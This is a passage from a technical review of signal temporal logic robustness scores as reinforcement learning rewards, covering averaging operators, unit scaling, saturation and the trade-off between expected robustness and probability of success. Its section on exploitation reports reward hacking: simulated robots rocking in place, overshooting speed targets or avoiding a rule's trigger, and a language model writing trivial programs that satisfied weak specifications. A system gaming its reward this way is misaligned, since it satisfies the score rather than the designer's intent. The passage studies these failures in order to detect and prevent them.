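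Even with a sound score, safe moments can offset dangerous ones. Suppose the second robot passes the obstacle with 10 cm to spare, so its margins are 3, 3, 3, 3 and 0.1. Its arithmetic-geometric mean is 2.09, compared with 0.2 for the robot that always keeps 20 cm away. An agent trained on this score would prefer the closer pass, even though a 10 cm disturbance could cause a collision.

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2024), in *Generalized Mean Robustness for Signal Temporal Logic*, make this preference adjustable. They build scores from power means and related averages, with parameters that set how conservative the score is, and show that many earlier scores are special cases. The power mean of m positive numbers is

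( (a₁ᵖ + … + a_mᵖ) / m )^{1/p}

For the margins 3, 3, 3, 3 and 0.1, the exponent p has a large effect:

| Exponent p | 1 (plain average) | near 0 (geometric mean) | −1 | −10 | −∞ (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power mean | 2.42 | 1.52 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.1 |

The robot that keeps a steady 20 cm scores 0.2 at every exponent p. It ranks first only if p is below about −2.3. At those exponents, the smallest margin mostly determines the score, and much of the benefit of averaging is lost.

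### Shifting events in time

Averaged operators mix safety margins in distance and time, while Donzé and Maler's time robustness measures time alone. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes time robustness as the largest shift of the whole trajectory that leaves the formula's truth value unchanged. It is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it doesn't. Shifts to earlier and later times have separate values.

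In the five-step example, the robot enters the goal at step 3, and the deadline is step 4. It could arrive at most one step later and still succeed, so its time robustness against delays is 1. If it had entered at step 1 and stayed, the value would be 3.

Unlike the spatial score, time robustness is the same for a robot one millimetre inside the goal as for one 30 cm inside, although a small position error would put the first robot outside. It also doesn't reflect how closely a robot passes a fixed obstacle, since a delay doesn't change that distance. As a reward it would be coarse, because it changes only in whole time steps.

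Akazaki and Hasuo relate their averages to the two measures by plotting, for every required margin c, how long the trajectory keeps a margin of at least c. Averaged "always" roughly computes the area under this curve, so one second at a margin of 1 m counts as much as ten seconds at 10 cm.

Wang and colleagues also use a score that doesn't trade the two against each other. It is the lowest classical robustness under any delay up to a limit the engineer chooses. For "eventually at the goal" in the five-step example, the score is 0.3 if the limit is zero. With a limit of one step, the score is 0.2, because a robot running one step late has only reached a depth of 0.2 by the deadline. With a limit of two steps, the score drops to −1. A positive score guarantees that the robot succeeds even if it runs late by any amount up to the limit. A later section describes policies trained with this score.

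## Units, unbounded margins and saturation

A formula fixes the sign of each margin but not its size. If h(x) is the distance to the obstacle's edge, then h(x) ≥ 0, 100·h(x) ≥ 0 and h(x)³ ≥ 0 define the same predicate but give an agent different rewards.

Suppose a robot has to stay clear of an obstacle and also keep its tilt below a limit. It is 0.1 m from the obstacle and 0.3 rad below the tilt limit:

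| Obstacle margin | Value | Tilt margin | Score | Gain from 1 cm more clearance | Gain from 0.01 rad less tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h, in metres | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 100·h, in centimetres | 10 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.01 |
| h³ | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0 |

Measuring distance in centimetres instead of metres changes the only way the agent can earn more reward, from keeping further away from the obstacle to tilting less. Cubing the distance margin also reduces the penalty for small collisions. With distance in metres, driving 20 cm into the obstacle gives a margin of −0.008, which lowers the score less than exceeding the tilt limit by 0.01 radians.

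Rescaling margins differently can change how the classical score ρ ranks trajectories. Applying the same increasing function to every margin preserves their order; for example, the smaller of two cubes is the cube of the smaller number. If that function g also satisfies g(−a) = −g(a), ρ becomes g(ρ) and all trajectories keep their ranking. The scale-invariance that Varnai and Dimarogonas ask of an "and" operator covers only a common factor on all margins, so it does not guarantee the same ranking when the units of one predicate change.

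Some of the smoother operators behave differently even when all margins are multiplied by the same factor. With margins of 0.3 m and 0.1 m, the log-sum-exp minimum at k = 10 gives the larger margin 12 percent of the gradient. With the same margins in centimetres and the same k, the larger margin gets almost none. SSS, the operator of Singh and Saha, returns 0.19 for this pair in metres, but 10, the exact minimum, in centimetres. An engineer who changes units therefore has to retune the operators' constants.

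### Bounded and unbounded margins

Some margins have a natural upper limit. In Singh and Saha's formula for the one-legged hopper, the angle margin is 1 − |a|, which cannot exceed 1, and the length of the body limits the height margin. The progress margin has no such limit. At the first step of a run they recorded, the margins were −0.44 for progress, 0.52 for height and 0.90 for the angle. When the score is the exact minimum of the margins, going faster raises it only until the progress margin reaches the height margin of about 0.52. Singh and Saha note that the score of a whole formula therefore often reflects only its safety part.

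When requirements joined by "and" fail, the unbounded margin determines the reward. An engine can exceed its speed limit by 2,000 revolutions per minute (rpm), while a gearbox can be at most a few gears short of its target. The engine's margin is then the minimum, so shifting up a gear doesn't change the reward. With "or", which takes the maximum, the unbounded margin determines the reward when its requirement is satisfied.

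Unbounded margins also make learning harder for the critic, which has to fit values in the thousands early in training and still distinguish differences of a few tenths later.

### The scale problem in fault-finding

Researchers in falsification, the automated search for faults, met this difficulty early. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call it the scale problem. One of their examples requires a car to drive faster than 20 whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 rpm. At each moment the score is

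max(4000 − rpm, speed − 20)

The first number, in revolutions per minute, can be in the thousands and the second is in the tens, so the first often masks the second. Using revolutions per hour would turn 4,000 into 240,000 and worsen the masking.

To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues multiplied one output of a simulated system by a power of ten and changed the constants in the formula to match. Every input kept its verdict, and only the score changed. They then ran the falsification tool Breach 30 times on each version. Its search samples a batch of inputs, keeps those with the best scores and samples the next batch near them. For the formula "always speed below a limit and engine below 4,780 rpm", with five different speed limits, the average number of successes was:

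| Factor on speed | 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach, with the usual minimum | 29.6 | 11.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Bandit method | 29.4 | 28.0 | 27.6 | 28.0 |

An engineer might choose the factor of 10 to bring the two signals to a similar size, but it nearly eliminated the successes. (Zhang and colleagues report a drop from 14.1 to 0.4, but the 14.1 includes easier speed limits that they did not rescale.) The engine in this model never exceeds 4,780 rpm, so the search can succeed only by breaking the speed limit. Small speed margins kept the search focused on speed, whereas comparable margins directed it toward an rpm limit that the engine couldn't reach.

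The size of the effect varied. In a fuel-control model, multiplying the critical signal by 100 cut the average number of successes from 14.4 to 5.2. For a rule linking gear and speed, a factor of 10 cut the average from 20.2 to 15.4, but a factor of 1,000 lowered it only to 19.8.

Scaling factors therefore act as priorities, and equal sizes aren't necessarily right. The same should hold for a reward based on the minimum. If the scaling gives the lowest value to a requirement the agent can't improve, the agent gets no reward for progress on the others.

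The bandit method in the table avoids comparing the two margins at all. It takes its name from the problem of a gambler who has to find out which of several slot machines pays best. In each round it picks one of the two requirements and tries to break that one alone. It prefers the requirement with the larger gain so far:

gain = (highest score so far − latest score) / highest score so far

Both scores belong to the same requirement, so the units cancel. A bonus for rarely chosen requirements keeps the search from settling too early. The method also did clearly better in the original units, by 28.0 to 11.2, so some of its advantage probably comes from trying both requirements rather than from ignoring units. The method doesn't carry over directly to rewards, because breaking either half of a conjunction breaks the whole, while a learning agent has to satisfy both halves in the same episode.

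### Ranks instead of margins

The task in Sato, Waga and Hasuo (2020), *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis*, is closer to that of a learning agent, because the search has to satisfy every requirement. A car has to reach third gear within 30 seconds while its speed stays at or below 60 and its engine at or below 2,400 rpm. They compare three candidate inputs:

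| Candidate | Engine margin | Speed margin | Gear margin | Minimum | Minimum with engine speed in thousands | Rank total (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 59.9 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 7 |
| 2 | −9 | 2 | 1 | −9 | −0.009 | 5 |
| 3 | −180 | 2 | −1 | −180 | −1 | 8 |

Candidate 1, a car with the brake fully on and no throttle, ranks first under the minimum. Candidate 2 exceeds the engine speed limit by 9 rpm but meets every other requirement. It would rank first if engine speed were measured in thousands of rpm.

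Sato and colleagues use ranks, which don't depend on units. They choose one requirement as the objective and treat the others as constraints. Each candidate's total is the sum of its rank by number of broken constraints, its rank on each constraint and, if any candidate in the batch meets all constraints, its rank on the objective. Candidates that satisfy a constraint share first place on it, so a large margin on one constraint can't make up for failing another. With 20 trials per setting, the numbers of successes were:

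| Engine limit, in rpm | 2,500 | 2,400 | 2,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual minimum, same optimizer | 20 | 7 | 0 |
| Ranks, engine speed as objective | 20 | 19 | 9 |
| Ranks, gear as objective | 20 | 6 | 0 |

Ranks helped a lot on the hard versions, but only with the right objective. Most failed searches that used the minimum stopped because the score no longer improved. It stalled because the gear margin had become the minimum, and a gear changes only in whole steps.

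Another drawback of using rank as a reward is that it depends on the other candidates in the batch, so the best of ten poor trajectories gets the same rank as the best of ten good ones. A search that only sorts its candidates can still use ranks, but a critic can't easily learn from them because the reward for a given trajectory keeps changing as the agent improves.

### Putting margins on one scale

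Signed distance removes some of the freedom in choosing the function. The functions h, 100·h and h³ are zero at the same places, so they all give the same distance from the obstacle, 0.1 m. Signed distance takes some computation when the region has a complicated shape, and it doesn't make metres comparable with radians.

Dividing by a known range does make them comparable. Singh and Saha describe the version that goes with the arithmetic-geometric mean. It rescales both the signal and its threshold to between −1 and 1 and takes half the difference. For a signal x between L and U and the predicate x ≥ c, this simplifies to

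(x − c) / (U − L)

which is the margin divided by the signal's range. If the distance to the obstacle can be anything from 0 to 5 m, a margin of 0.1 m becomes 0.02, and so does a margin of 10 cm out of 500. The engineer now has to choose the range instead of the unit, however. In a hall 50 m long, the same clearance becomes 0.002. For a speed with no known maximum, the range is a guess.

The engineer could instead divide each margin by the largest disturbance expected in it. If the position can be off by 5 cm and the tilt by 0.2 rad, the margins in the example become 0.1/0.05 = 2 and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, and the score is 1.5. This keeps the physical meaning of robustness, because any score above 1 guarantees that the trajectory still satisfies the formula under the expected disturbances. Learning may still be hard, because the agent may be unable to improve the requirement with the smallest scaled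 margin.

Learned weights are riskier. Multiplying a margin by a positive weight does not change its sign, so the formula keeps its meaning. But if training can adjust the weights to raise the reward, it will shrink the weights of negative margins. For example, halving a weight can raise a weighted margin from −2 to −1 without any change in the robot's behaviour. The weights therefore have to be learned from another signal, such as the relative progress that the bandit method measures.

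### Where to put the knee

Saturation limits how large a margin can get. Clipping does it abruptly:

clip(h) = max(−a, min(h, b))

The hyperbolic tangent bounds the margin h gradually. The function c·tanh(h/c) is almost equal to h near zero and levels off at −c and c. The region where the curve flattens is called its knee.

Applying the same saturation to every margin doesn't solve the scale problem. Because tanh preserves order, the tilt margin is still the minimum when the margins are 10 cm and 0.3 rad. Saturation matters when the values are added or averaged, as in a return over time steps. In the earlier comparison, a robot with obstacle margins of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −0.5 collected 11.5, and one that kept a steady 0.2 collected 1. With an upper limit of 0.2, the colliding robot gets 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the safe one still gets 1. Saturation thus removes the incentive to overshoot, and the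 next section reports that trained agents do follow this incentive. Bozkurt and colleagues cap their automaton rewards in this way, one unit inside each region.

A lower limit has a cost, because it also flattens the reward far from the goal, where the agent needs guidance most. The slope of c·tanh(h/c) is

1 / cosh²(h/c)

The slope is 1 at the edge of the goal and falls to 10 percent of that at h = ±1.82·c. If the robot starts 3 m from its goal and the engineer wants the slope there to be at least 10 percent, c must be at least 3/1.82 = 1.65 m. If the slope should also drop to 10 percent once the robot is 0.5 m inside the goal, c can be at most 0.27 m, so no single value of c meets both requirements.

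The solution is to use one constant for negative margins and another for positive ones. Both halves have a slope of 1 at zero, so they join without a kink, and the margin keeps its sign. If the formula contains "not", the engineer has to move it down to the predicates first, because negating the margin would swap the two constants.

The goal margins of the five-step example, −3, −2, −1, 0.2 and 0.3, show the effect on an agent that earns the increase in its best margin so far:

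| Treatment of the margin | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Clipped at −1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| tanh with c = 1 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| tanh with c = 1.65 below zero and 0.27 above | 0.18 | 0.49 | 1.06 | 0.05 |
| Clipped at −3 and 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |

When the algorithm only samples the reward, the method in the last row is a strong choice. The lower limit is the robustness at the farthest point from which the agent has to find its way, and the upper limit is the margin that the engineer wants. The upper limit should be at least as large as the expected disturbance. If it were zero, the agent would gain nothing by moving away from the edge, where a small disturbance makes it fail.

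In a conjunction, an upper limit on one margin also caps the others. If the obstacle margin is capped at 0.2, so is the conjunction, and any tilt margin beyond 0.2 rad adds no reward. This is another reason to divide each margin by its expected disturbance before applying a limit. A single limit, such as 2, then means twice the expected disturbance for every requirement.

### Moving the threshold

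The engineer can also change a margin by moving the threshold in its predicate, which shifts it by a constant. Singh and Saha tested this on the hopper with their SSS operator and the formula

F[0,10](p > ε) ∧ G[0,15](height > 0.7 ∧ |angle| < 1)

They trained a controller for each of four values of ε and tested it from 100 random seeds:

| Threshold ε | Distance covered | Control cost | Safe runs | Gym's own reward |
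|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.91 | 1,141 | 100 of 100 | 2,985 |
| 0.5 | 20.67 | 1,519 | 100 of 100 | 3,579 |
| 1 | −0.02 | 12 | 0 of 100 | 3 |
| 2 | −0.02 | 17 | 0 of 100 | 3 |

The paper describes p as the distance covered, although its main formula for the hopper uses speed. In its explanation, a threshold of 0.5 gives less reward than 0.1 for the same distance, so the agent has to work harder. But raising the threshold subtracts a constant from every reward, which doesn't by itself make extra effort more worthwhile.

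If p is the speed, the shape of SSS is a better explanation. As shown earlier, SSS starts to fall when its largest input is more than about 1.8 above its smallest, so past a certain speed, going faster lowers the reward. Raising the threshold by 0.4 raises that speed by 0.4 m/s. This roughly fits the increase in average speed over Gym's eight-second episodes, from about 2.0 to 2.6 m/s. With only one controller per threshold, luck in training could also explain the difference.

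Singh and Saha attribute the failures at 1 and 2 to the agent having to hop so fast that it falls, but the measurements don't support this. The hopper ended two centimetres behind its starting point, and the controller trained at 0.5 averaged more than 2 m/s without falling. Gym's own reward for the hopper is 1 per step plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort, so a total of 3 means these episodes lasted only about six steps out of a possible 1,000.

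The sign of the rewards is a more likely cause. In Singh and Saha's recorded run, the SSS score at the first step was −0.12 with a threshold of 0.5, and a threshold of 1 or 2 lowers it further. The agent then does best by ending the episode, as in the earlier examples of negative rewards, and here it can do so by falling at once. Adding a constant to every reward while keeping the threshold at 1 or 2 would test this explanation.

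## How agents exploit the score

Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns reward in a way its designer didn't intend. An example would be a hopper that learns to fall over because it loses reward for every step it stays upright. Researchers turned to temporal logic partly to prevent this. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) warns that robots can exploit imperfect reward functions, and proposes robustness as a better reward. Using a formula prevents some exploits, since progress can't make up for a collision under the classical score, but others remain possible.

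Exploitation here means a high score obtained by behaviour that the formula's author did not want. The fault can lie in the formula or in the score. If the formula is at fault, the behaviour satisfies it, so even a plain true-or-false reward would accept the behaviour, and the author has to rewrite the formula. If the score is at fault, it ranks a violation too highly or adds an incentive that the formula doesn't contain, and the author needs a different score. (*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking differently, into flawed reward signals and environments with bugs or missing constraints. Both faults discussed here belong mainly to the first group.)

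### Five scores on six robots

The best evidence comes from Singh and Saha, who trained six simulated robots from Gym with five versions of the robustness score. Most of their formulas combine a progress requirement with a safety requirement. For the four-legged Ant, with time in steps and speed in metres per second, the formula is

F[0,5](speed > 0.2) ∧ G[0,10](0.2 < height < 1)

The HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that can't fall over, only has to exceed a speed of 0.1 at some point in every ten steps. The reward at each step was the score of the most recent window. The learning algorithm was soft actor-critic, a standard method that trains a policy and a critic together, and it ran for a million steps on most robots. Singh and Saha then tested each trained controller with 100 random seeds. The table gives the average distance covered, in metres, and in brackets the number of runs out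 of 100 that never broke the safety requirement:

| Robot | Classical | Arithmetic-geometric mean | Log-sum-exp, k = 1 | Varnai-Dimarogonas, ν = 3 | SSS, μ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 308 | 406 | 112 | 471 | 542 |
| Hopper | 12.1 (99) | 12.7 (0) | 0.02 (0) | 14.0 (100) | 17.3 (100) |
| Ant | 35.0 (99) | 40.0 (100) | 0.32 (100) | 38.6 (100) | 85.0 (100) |
| Walker | 8.6 (99) | −0.07 (0) | −0.08 (0) | −4.5 (94) | 18.7 (100) |
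| Swimmer | −1.6 (100) | 0.78 (100) | 0.25 (100) | 0.05 (3) | 7.2 (99) |
| Humanoid | 6.7 (99) | 18.4 (100) | 2.3 (100) | 7.9 (100) | 26.8 (100) |

SSS covers the most distance on every robot. But the 100 seeds vary only the test, not the training, so luck in a single training run could account for some of the gaps. In a separate experiment, a HalfCheetah trained with SSS for a million steps covered 416 m instead of 542, which is less than the Varnai-Dimarogonas controller managed. (The margins printed for that experiment suggest that its formula used distance instead of speed, so it may not be an exact repeat.)

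### Standing still

The Ant trained with log-sum-exp moved 32 centimetres and was safe in all 100 runs. Its control cost, a measure of motor effort, was under 2 percent of the SSS Ant's. The log-sum-exp Swimmer moved 25 centimetres and was also safe in every run. Singh and Saha point out that a robot that hardly moves can easily meet the Swimmer's safety requirement. Ranked by safety alone, these two controllers would be among the best.

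The smoothing constant is a likely cause. Singh and Saha tested log-sum-exp only at k = 1 (they call the constant β). If it replaces every minimum and maximum in the formula, as they define it, the "always" over 11 steps pulls the Ant's safety score down to about −2.7 even at the ideal height. An Ant at rest has a progress score of 1.6, so the smooth minimum almost ignores progress, and no speed, however high, can add more than 0.014 to the reward per step. At k = 10 the same change would add up to 0.14, and under the classical score 0.6. The result therefore counts against one setting, not against log-sum-exp in general. (The scores Singh and Saha print for one Hopper run are closer to zero than this definition gives, so their software may have smoothed less.)

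In that Hopper run, the log-sum-exp score stayed negative even when all the margins were positive. Negative rewards again favour ending the episode early, and the Hopper trained with log-sum-exp fell about 30 steps into every 1,000-step test.

The formula itself may also be to blame for the Ant's behaviour. Singh and Saha report each controller's average margin, which is the classical score of the whole formula averaged over the run. For the log-sum-exp Ant it is +0.21. The classical score can't exceed the progress margin, so the Ant's best speed in each six-step window must have averaged at least 0.41 m/s. A steady walk at that speed would have covered about 20 metres in Gym's 50 seconds. The numbers are consistent with an Ant that rocks back and forth, which satisfies "at some point in the next five steps, move forward faster than 0.2" without going anywhere. Each forward lunge also counts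 in every window that contains it.

In the Swimmer task, the controllers trained with the classical score and with SSS have the same average margin, 0.37, but the first finished 1.6 m behind its starting point and the second 7.2 m ahead. Singh and Saha conclude that the classical controller doesn't produce the right control inputs, though judged by the formula it did as well as the SSS controller. A requirement on peak speed doesn't ensure that the robot moves forward overall, so a designer who wants that should set a requirement on the distance covered over a longer period.

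### Overshooting

The HalfCheetah formula is satisfied at 0.1 m/s. The classical controller averaged about 6 m/s and the SSS controller about 11. The log-sum-exp controller was the slowest, at more than 2 m/s. The formula has only one predicate, and its margin has no upper limit, so every extra metre per second increases the reward under all five scores. This is a fault of the score, since a true-or-false reward would give an agent no reason to run faster than the threshold.

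Singh and Saha also trained the HalfCheetah with SSS for longer. After two million steps, it ran so fast that its front leg sometimes hit its back leg. The average distance rose only from 416 to 464 m, while the standard deviation between test runs rose from 8 to 206 m. Its formula did not require any speed or distance beyond the crawl.

Whether this counts as exploitation depends on what the formula's author wanted. Gym's stated goal for the robot is to run forward as fast as possible, and Singh and Saha grade their controllers by distance and by Gym's own reward, so overshooting counts as success. They write that one should understand the formula through the rewards it generates. That is consistent, but it gives up a main attraction of formulas, that a person can read one and know what the robot will try to do. A warehouse operator who wrote "faster than 0.1" and got a robot running at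 11 m/s would call it a fault. Clipping the margin at the desired speed removes the incentive to go faster.

Measuring performance by distance also makes the classical score look worse than it is. The Ant's height margin can't exceed 0.4, because the permitted range is 0.8 m wide. Under the exact minimum, speed therefore stops adding reward at 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 m/s. The classical Ant averaged 0.7 m/s and would have earned little more reward by going farther than its 35 metres, so the short distance is poor evidence that it failed to learn.

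### Trading safety margin for speed

The Ant trained with SSS covered 85 m, compared with 35 m for the Ant trained with classical robustness, but its average margin was lower, at 0.30 compared with 0.32. The Humanoid also went farther with SSS, covering 26.8 m compared with 6.7 m, and its margin was 0.27 compared with 0.28. Singh and Saha explain that faster movement requires actions with less safety margin. SSS allows this trade-off because a gain on one requirement can offset a loss on another.

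This is a mild trade, and most engineers would probably accept it: two centimetres of average margin for more than twice the distance, with no unsafe run in 100. It is still a departure from what robustness is supposed to measure, since the classical score ranks the slower Ant higher. The averages also don't show how close either robot came to its limits at the worst moment. (The Walker's margins can't settle the matter, because the table gives the classical controller 0.71, while the printed formula allows at most 0.6.)

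A positive average margin can hide safety violations. The Hopper trained with the arithmetic-geometric mean has an average margin of 0.58, yet it broke its safety requirement in all 100 runs. Its Gym reward suggests that it hopped well for roughly 600 steps and then fell. Good windows before the fall may have outweighed the bad ones at the end, both in the average margin and in the training return. The Hopper may also simply not have learned to hop for longer, and the published numbers are consistent with either explanation.

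### Avoiding the trigger

Many requirements have the form "whenever A happens, B must follow soon":

G( A → F[0,10] B )

Any trajectory on which A never happens satisfies a formula that requires B whenever A happens. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives the example of a requirement that applies only after a car exceeds a speed of 100 within 40 seconds, so any drive that stays below that speed for those 40 seconds satisfies it. Using robustness as the reward not only allows an agent to avoid A but also rewards it for doing so.

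To see why, write "A implies B" as "not A, or B". With a and b as the margins of A and B, the score at each moment is

max( −a, best b within the next ten steps )

and "always" takes the minimum over time. Suppose A is "in the pick-up zone" and B is "in the drop-off zone". A robot that does its job goes 0.3 m into the pick-up zone and then 0.2 m into the drop-off zone. While it is at its deepest point in the pick-up zone, the score is max(−0.3, 0.2) = 0.2, so the whole run scores at most 0.2. A robot that parks six metres from the pick-up zone and never moves scores at least 6, and seven metres away it would score 7. A true-or-false reward would treat the working robot and the parked one as equals. Robustness prefers the parked one by a factor of 30.

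The incentive also exists during training. Suppose the robot enters the pick-up zone by 0.3 m but gets no closer than 1 m to the drop-off zone. It scores max(−0.3, −1) = −0.3. Moving 0.1 m closer to the drop-off zone doesn't change the score, while entering the pick-up zone 0.1 m less deeply raises it by 0.1. Learning therefore steers the robot away from the task just as it has begun to do it.

*Interface-Aware Signal Temporal Logic* (Ferrère, Nickovic and colleagues, 2019) describes this effect in testing. In its example, a system must answer every request with a grant within two time units, and both signals count only at a value of 4 or more. The requests exceed this threshold by 1 and the grants fall short of it by 3. An engineer would expect a score of −3, but the classical score is −1 because lowering the requests by 1 would remove the obligation to grant them.

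Two scores can replace the single one. Output robustness treats the requests as fixed and measures only the response, which gives −3 in this example. If no request occurs, it is infinite. Input vacuity measures how far the requests alone are from creating an obligation. It is 0 in this example and 2 in another, where the requests never rise above 2. Both scores work well as diagnostics. Output robustness would make a poor reward if the agent controls the trigger, because avoiding the trigger would then give an infinite reward. It suits triggers the agent doesn't control, such as a traffic light.

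If the author wants A to happen, the formula has to require it. With the added conjunct F(A), the parked robot scores −6 and the working one still scores up to 0.2. If the robot has to keep collecting parcels, the author needs "always eventually A", because a single pick-up satisfies F(A). Capping the margin would remove the preference for parking far away, but parking would still satisfy the original formula. A reward based on the probability of satisfying that formula has the same problem, because a policy that never triggers the rule satisfies it with certainty.

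### How often this happens

Published examples are few, and none of the experiments discussed so far shows an agent trained on STL robustness learning to avoid a trigger. Most test formulas have the form "reach this and avoid that", which contains no trigger. Many papers also report only average scores or selected trajectories, which would not reveal this behavior.

*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) provides the closest evidence, from small grid worlds with formulas that are either true or false. In one, an agent had to cross a frozen lake to a goal without falling into a hole. Some routes included a special square, and an agent that stepped on it then had to visit a reset square. Routes with and without the special square were equally good. Agents rewarded only for satisfying the formula avoided the square more often than other equally successful agents. On a vacuity scale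 from 0 to 1, they scored 0.24 higher on average over 50 training runs, with a 95 percent interval from 0.15 to 0.33. Agents with potential-based shaping scored 0.17 lower. In a taxi world, every trained agent avoided the situation that would have required a maintenance visit.

Avoidance did no harm in either world, and sometimes it is what the rule's author wants. A car that never gets close enough to need emergency braking satisfies its braking rule in the best possible way, but its record doesn't show how well it brakes. Bacchiani's agents had no margins to increase, so these results show that agents find vacuous solutions even without the added incentive of a robustness score. How much a robustness score would strengthen the effect is untested.

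Program verification offers a clearer example of a faulty formula. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a language model to write programs by rewarding it when a verifier proves that a program meets its specification. The model soon settled on short, repetitive programs. Some specifications were too weak to define the task, and one included a helper function that already computed the answer, so the program only had to call it and return the result. The verifier worked correctly, and the remedy was to filter out bad specifications.

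### Checks that expose exploits

The simplest check is to report how often each conjunct holds, using the exact formula instead of the training score. Singh and Saha report this rate only for safety. A separate rate for progress would probably have revealed the problem with the log-sum-exp Swimmer, whose average margin was −0.06. The Ant might still have gone undetected, because rocking can satisfy both conjuncts.

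Detecting the Ant's exploit requires a held-out measure, one not used in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging real task metrics separately from the training reward, citing a drone that earns reward for covering users while dangerously draining its battery. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020) used a planner that maximized robustness and separately recorded each environment's usual reward, which the planner never used. On cart-pole, the planner earned the maximum usual reward of 200 in every run. On a task in which a car has to climb out of a valley, it averaged 89, just below the 90 that counts as solving the task. The formula required only that the car reach the top, so positive robustness doesn't measure effort, which the usual reward penalizes.

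A held-out measure can miss the same failures as the training reward. Measuring distance travelled can reveal that a robot is only rocking in place, but a robot that exceeds the intended speed will still score well. Anyone who wants a moderate speed has to measure how much time the robot spends above it.

Margins are more useful when engineers report them separately for each predicate, in its own units, with the lowest value in each run. The HalfCheetah's average margin of 12 m/s on a threshold of 0.1 makes overshooting obvious. For the Hopper trained with the arithmetic-geometric mean, the lowest height and angle margins would have shown the fall, which can't be seen in the average of 0.58. Margins reported this way would also show how much safety the SSS Ant gave up.

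For rules with a trigger, the engineer should count the runs in which the trigger occurred. Bacchiani's test is more general. It replaces B with "false" and checks the successful trajectories again. Any trajectory that still passes did not depend on B, and the share of such trajectories is the vacuity score. For signals with margins, the monitoring library in *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) supports the interface-aware version of STL. Singh and Saha computed their rewards with an earlier version of it, so this check would add little work.

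Retraining without the clause is a less reliable test of whether it influenced the agent. Bacchiani proves that when the reward depends only on satisfaction, any policy that is certain to satisfy the full formula is also optimal for the formula without the clause. The two trained agents may then differ only because they happened to find different policies that are equally good.

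## Average robustness against the probability of success

When chance affects a robot's motion, the same policy's robustness score, ρ, varies from run to run. The engineer then has to choose what training should maximize, usually either the average (or expected) robustness, E[ρ], or the probability that a run satisfies the formula, P(ρ ≥ 0).

They can conflict. Suppose a robot has to reach one of two goals and starts more than a metre from both. Policy A heads for a small goal nearby. In 99 percent of runs it gets 0.1 m inside, and in the rest it stops 0.1 m short. Policy B heads for a large goal across a patch of ice. In half of its runs it gets 2 m inside, and in the other half it gets stuck 1 m short. Their average scores are:

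A: 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × (−0.1) = 0.098
B: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5

B has the higher average robustness, even though it fails half the time. Bozkurt and colleagues say they maximize the probability of success instead because a policy can reach a high average through very high scores in a few runs while frequently violating the formula. They use average robustness only to evaluate finished policies.

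Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues (2013), in *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models*, split the average into its parts. If p is the probability of satisfaction and no run scores exactly zero, then

E[ρ] = p · m₊ + (1 − p) · m₋

where m₊ is the average score of the successful runs and m₋ that of the failed ones. Policy B has a much lower p than A, but its m₊ is twenty times as high.

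Capping the score limits this effect. With a cap of 0.1, B's average falls to −0.45 and A's stays at 0.098. A cap also makes the average informative about p. If no score exceeds u, the average can't exceed p · u, so p is at least the average divided by u. This lower bound is 98 percent for A, but only 25 percent for B without a cap.

### What the average adds

The probability of satisfaction is the same for every policy when all of them fail or all succeed. If the robot can't reach either goal in time, every policy has a probability of zero, so an agent that maximizes it may do anything. Average robustness still favours the policy that gets closest. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) makes this argument for the average. Several policies may also succeed in every run, and then only the robustness scores distinguish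 a policy that passes the obstacle at 1 cm from one that passes it at 1 m.

Robustness scores also help when an engineer has few test runs. After 100 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. The scores show how close each run came to failing.

Bartocci and colleagues demonstrate the value of the whole distribution on a small network of chemical reactions, in which the number of molecules X settles at either a low or a high level. They required X to rise to at least 300 within 10 time units and stay there for 15:

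F[0,10] G[0,15] (X ≥ 300)

The simulated system satisfied this requirement with probability 0.455. Its robustness averaged 170 in successful runs and −240 in failed ones, so it was not hovering around 300, although a system that did could have the same probability of success. The overall average of −53 describes neither group well.

They then varied one reaction rate over a wide range and found that average robustness and the probability of success rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.97. When they varied the threshold of 300 instead, the correlation was 0.84 and the relation looked S-shaped. Raising the threshold by one lowers every run's robustness by one, so the average falls steadily, but the probability hardly changes once nearly all runs fail. In a system like this, where one setting shifts most runs in the same direction, it makes little difference which of the two is used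 as the objective.

### A proof that the two objectives agree

Jones and colleagues tried to show when an agent can maximize average robustness and get the highest probability as well. Their proposition covers formulas of the form "eventually ψ", for an agent whose state is a short piece of its trajectory, as in the τ-MDP. It has three assumptions:

1. Each state either satisfies ψ for every trajectory that passes through it, or for none.
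2. The score of ψ has a lower and an upper limit.
3. A state nearer to the satisfying states, or deeper among them, scores at least as well. For every value x, its chance of scoring above x is at least as high.

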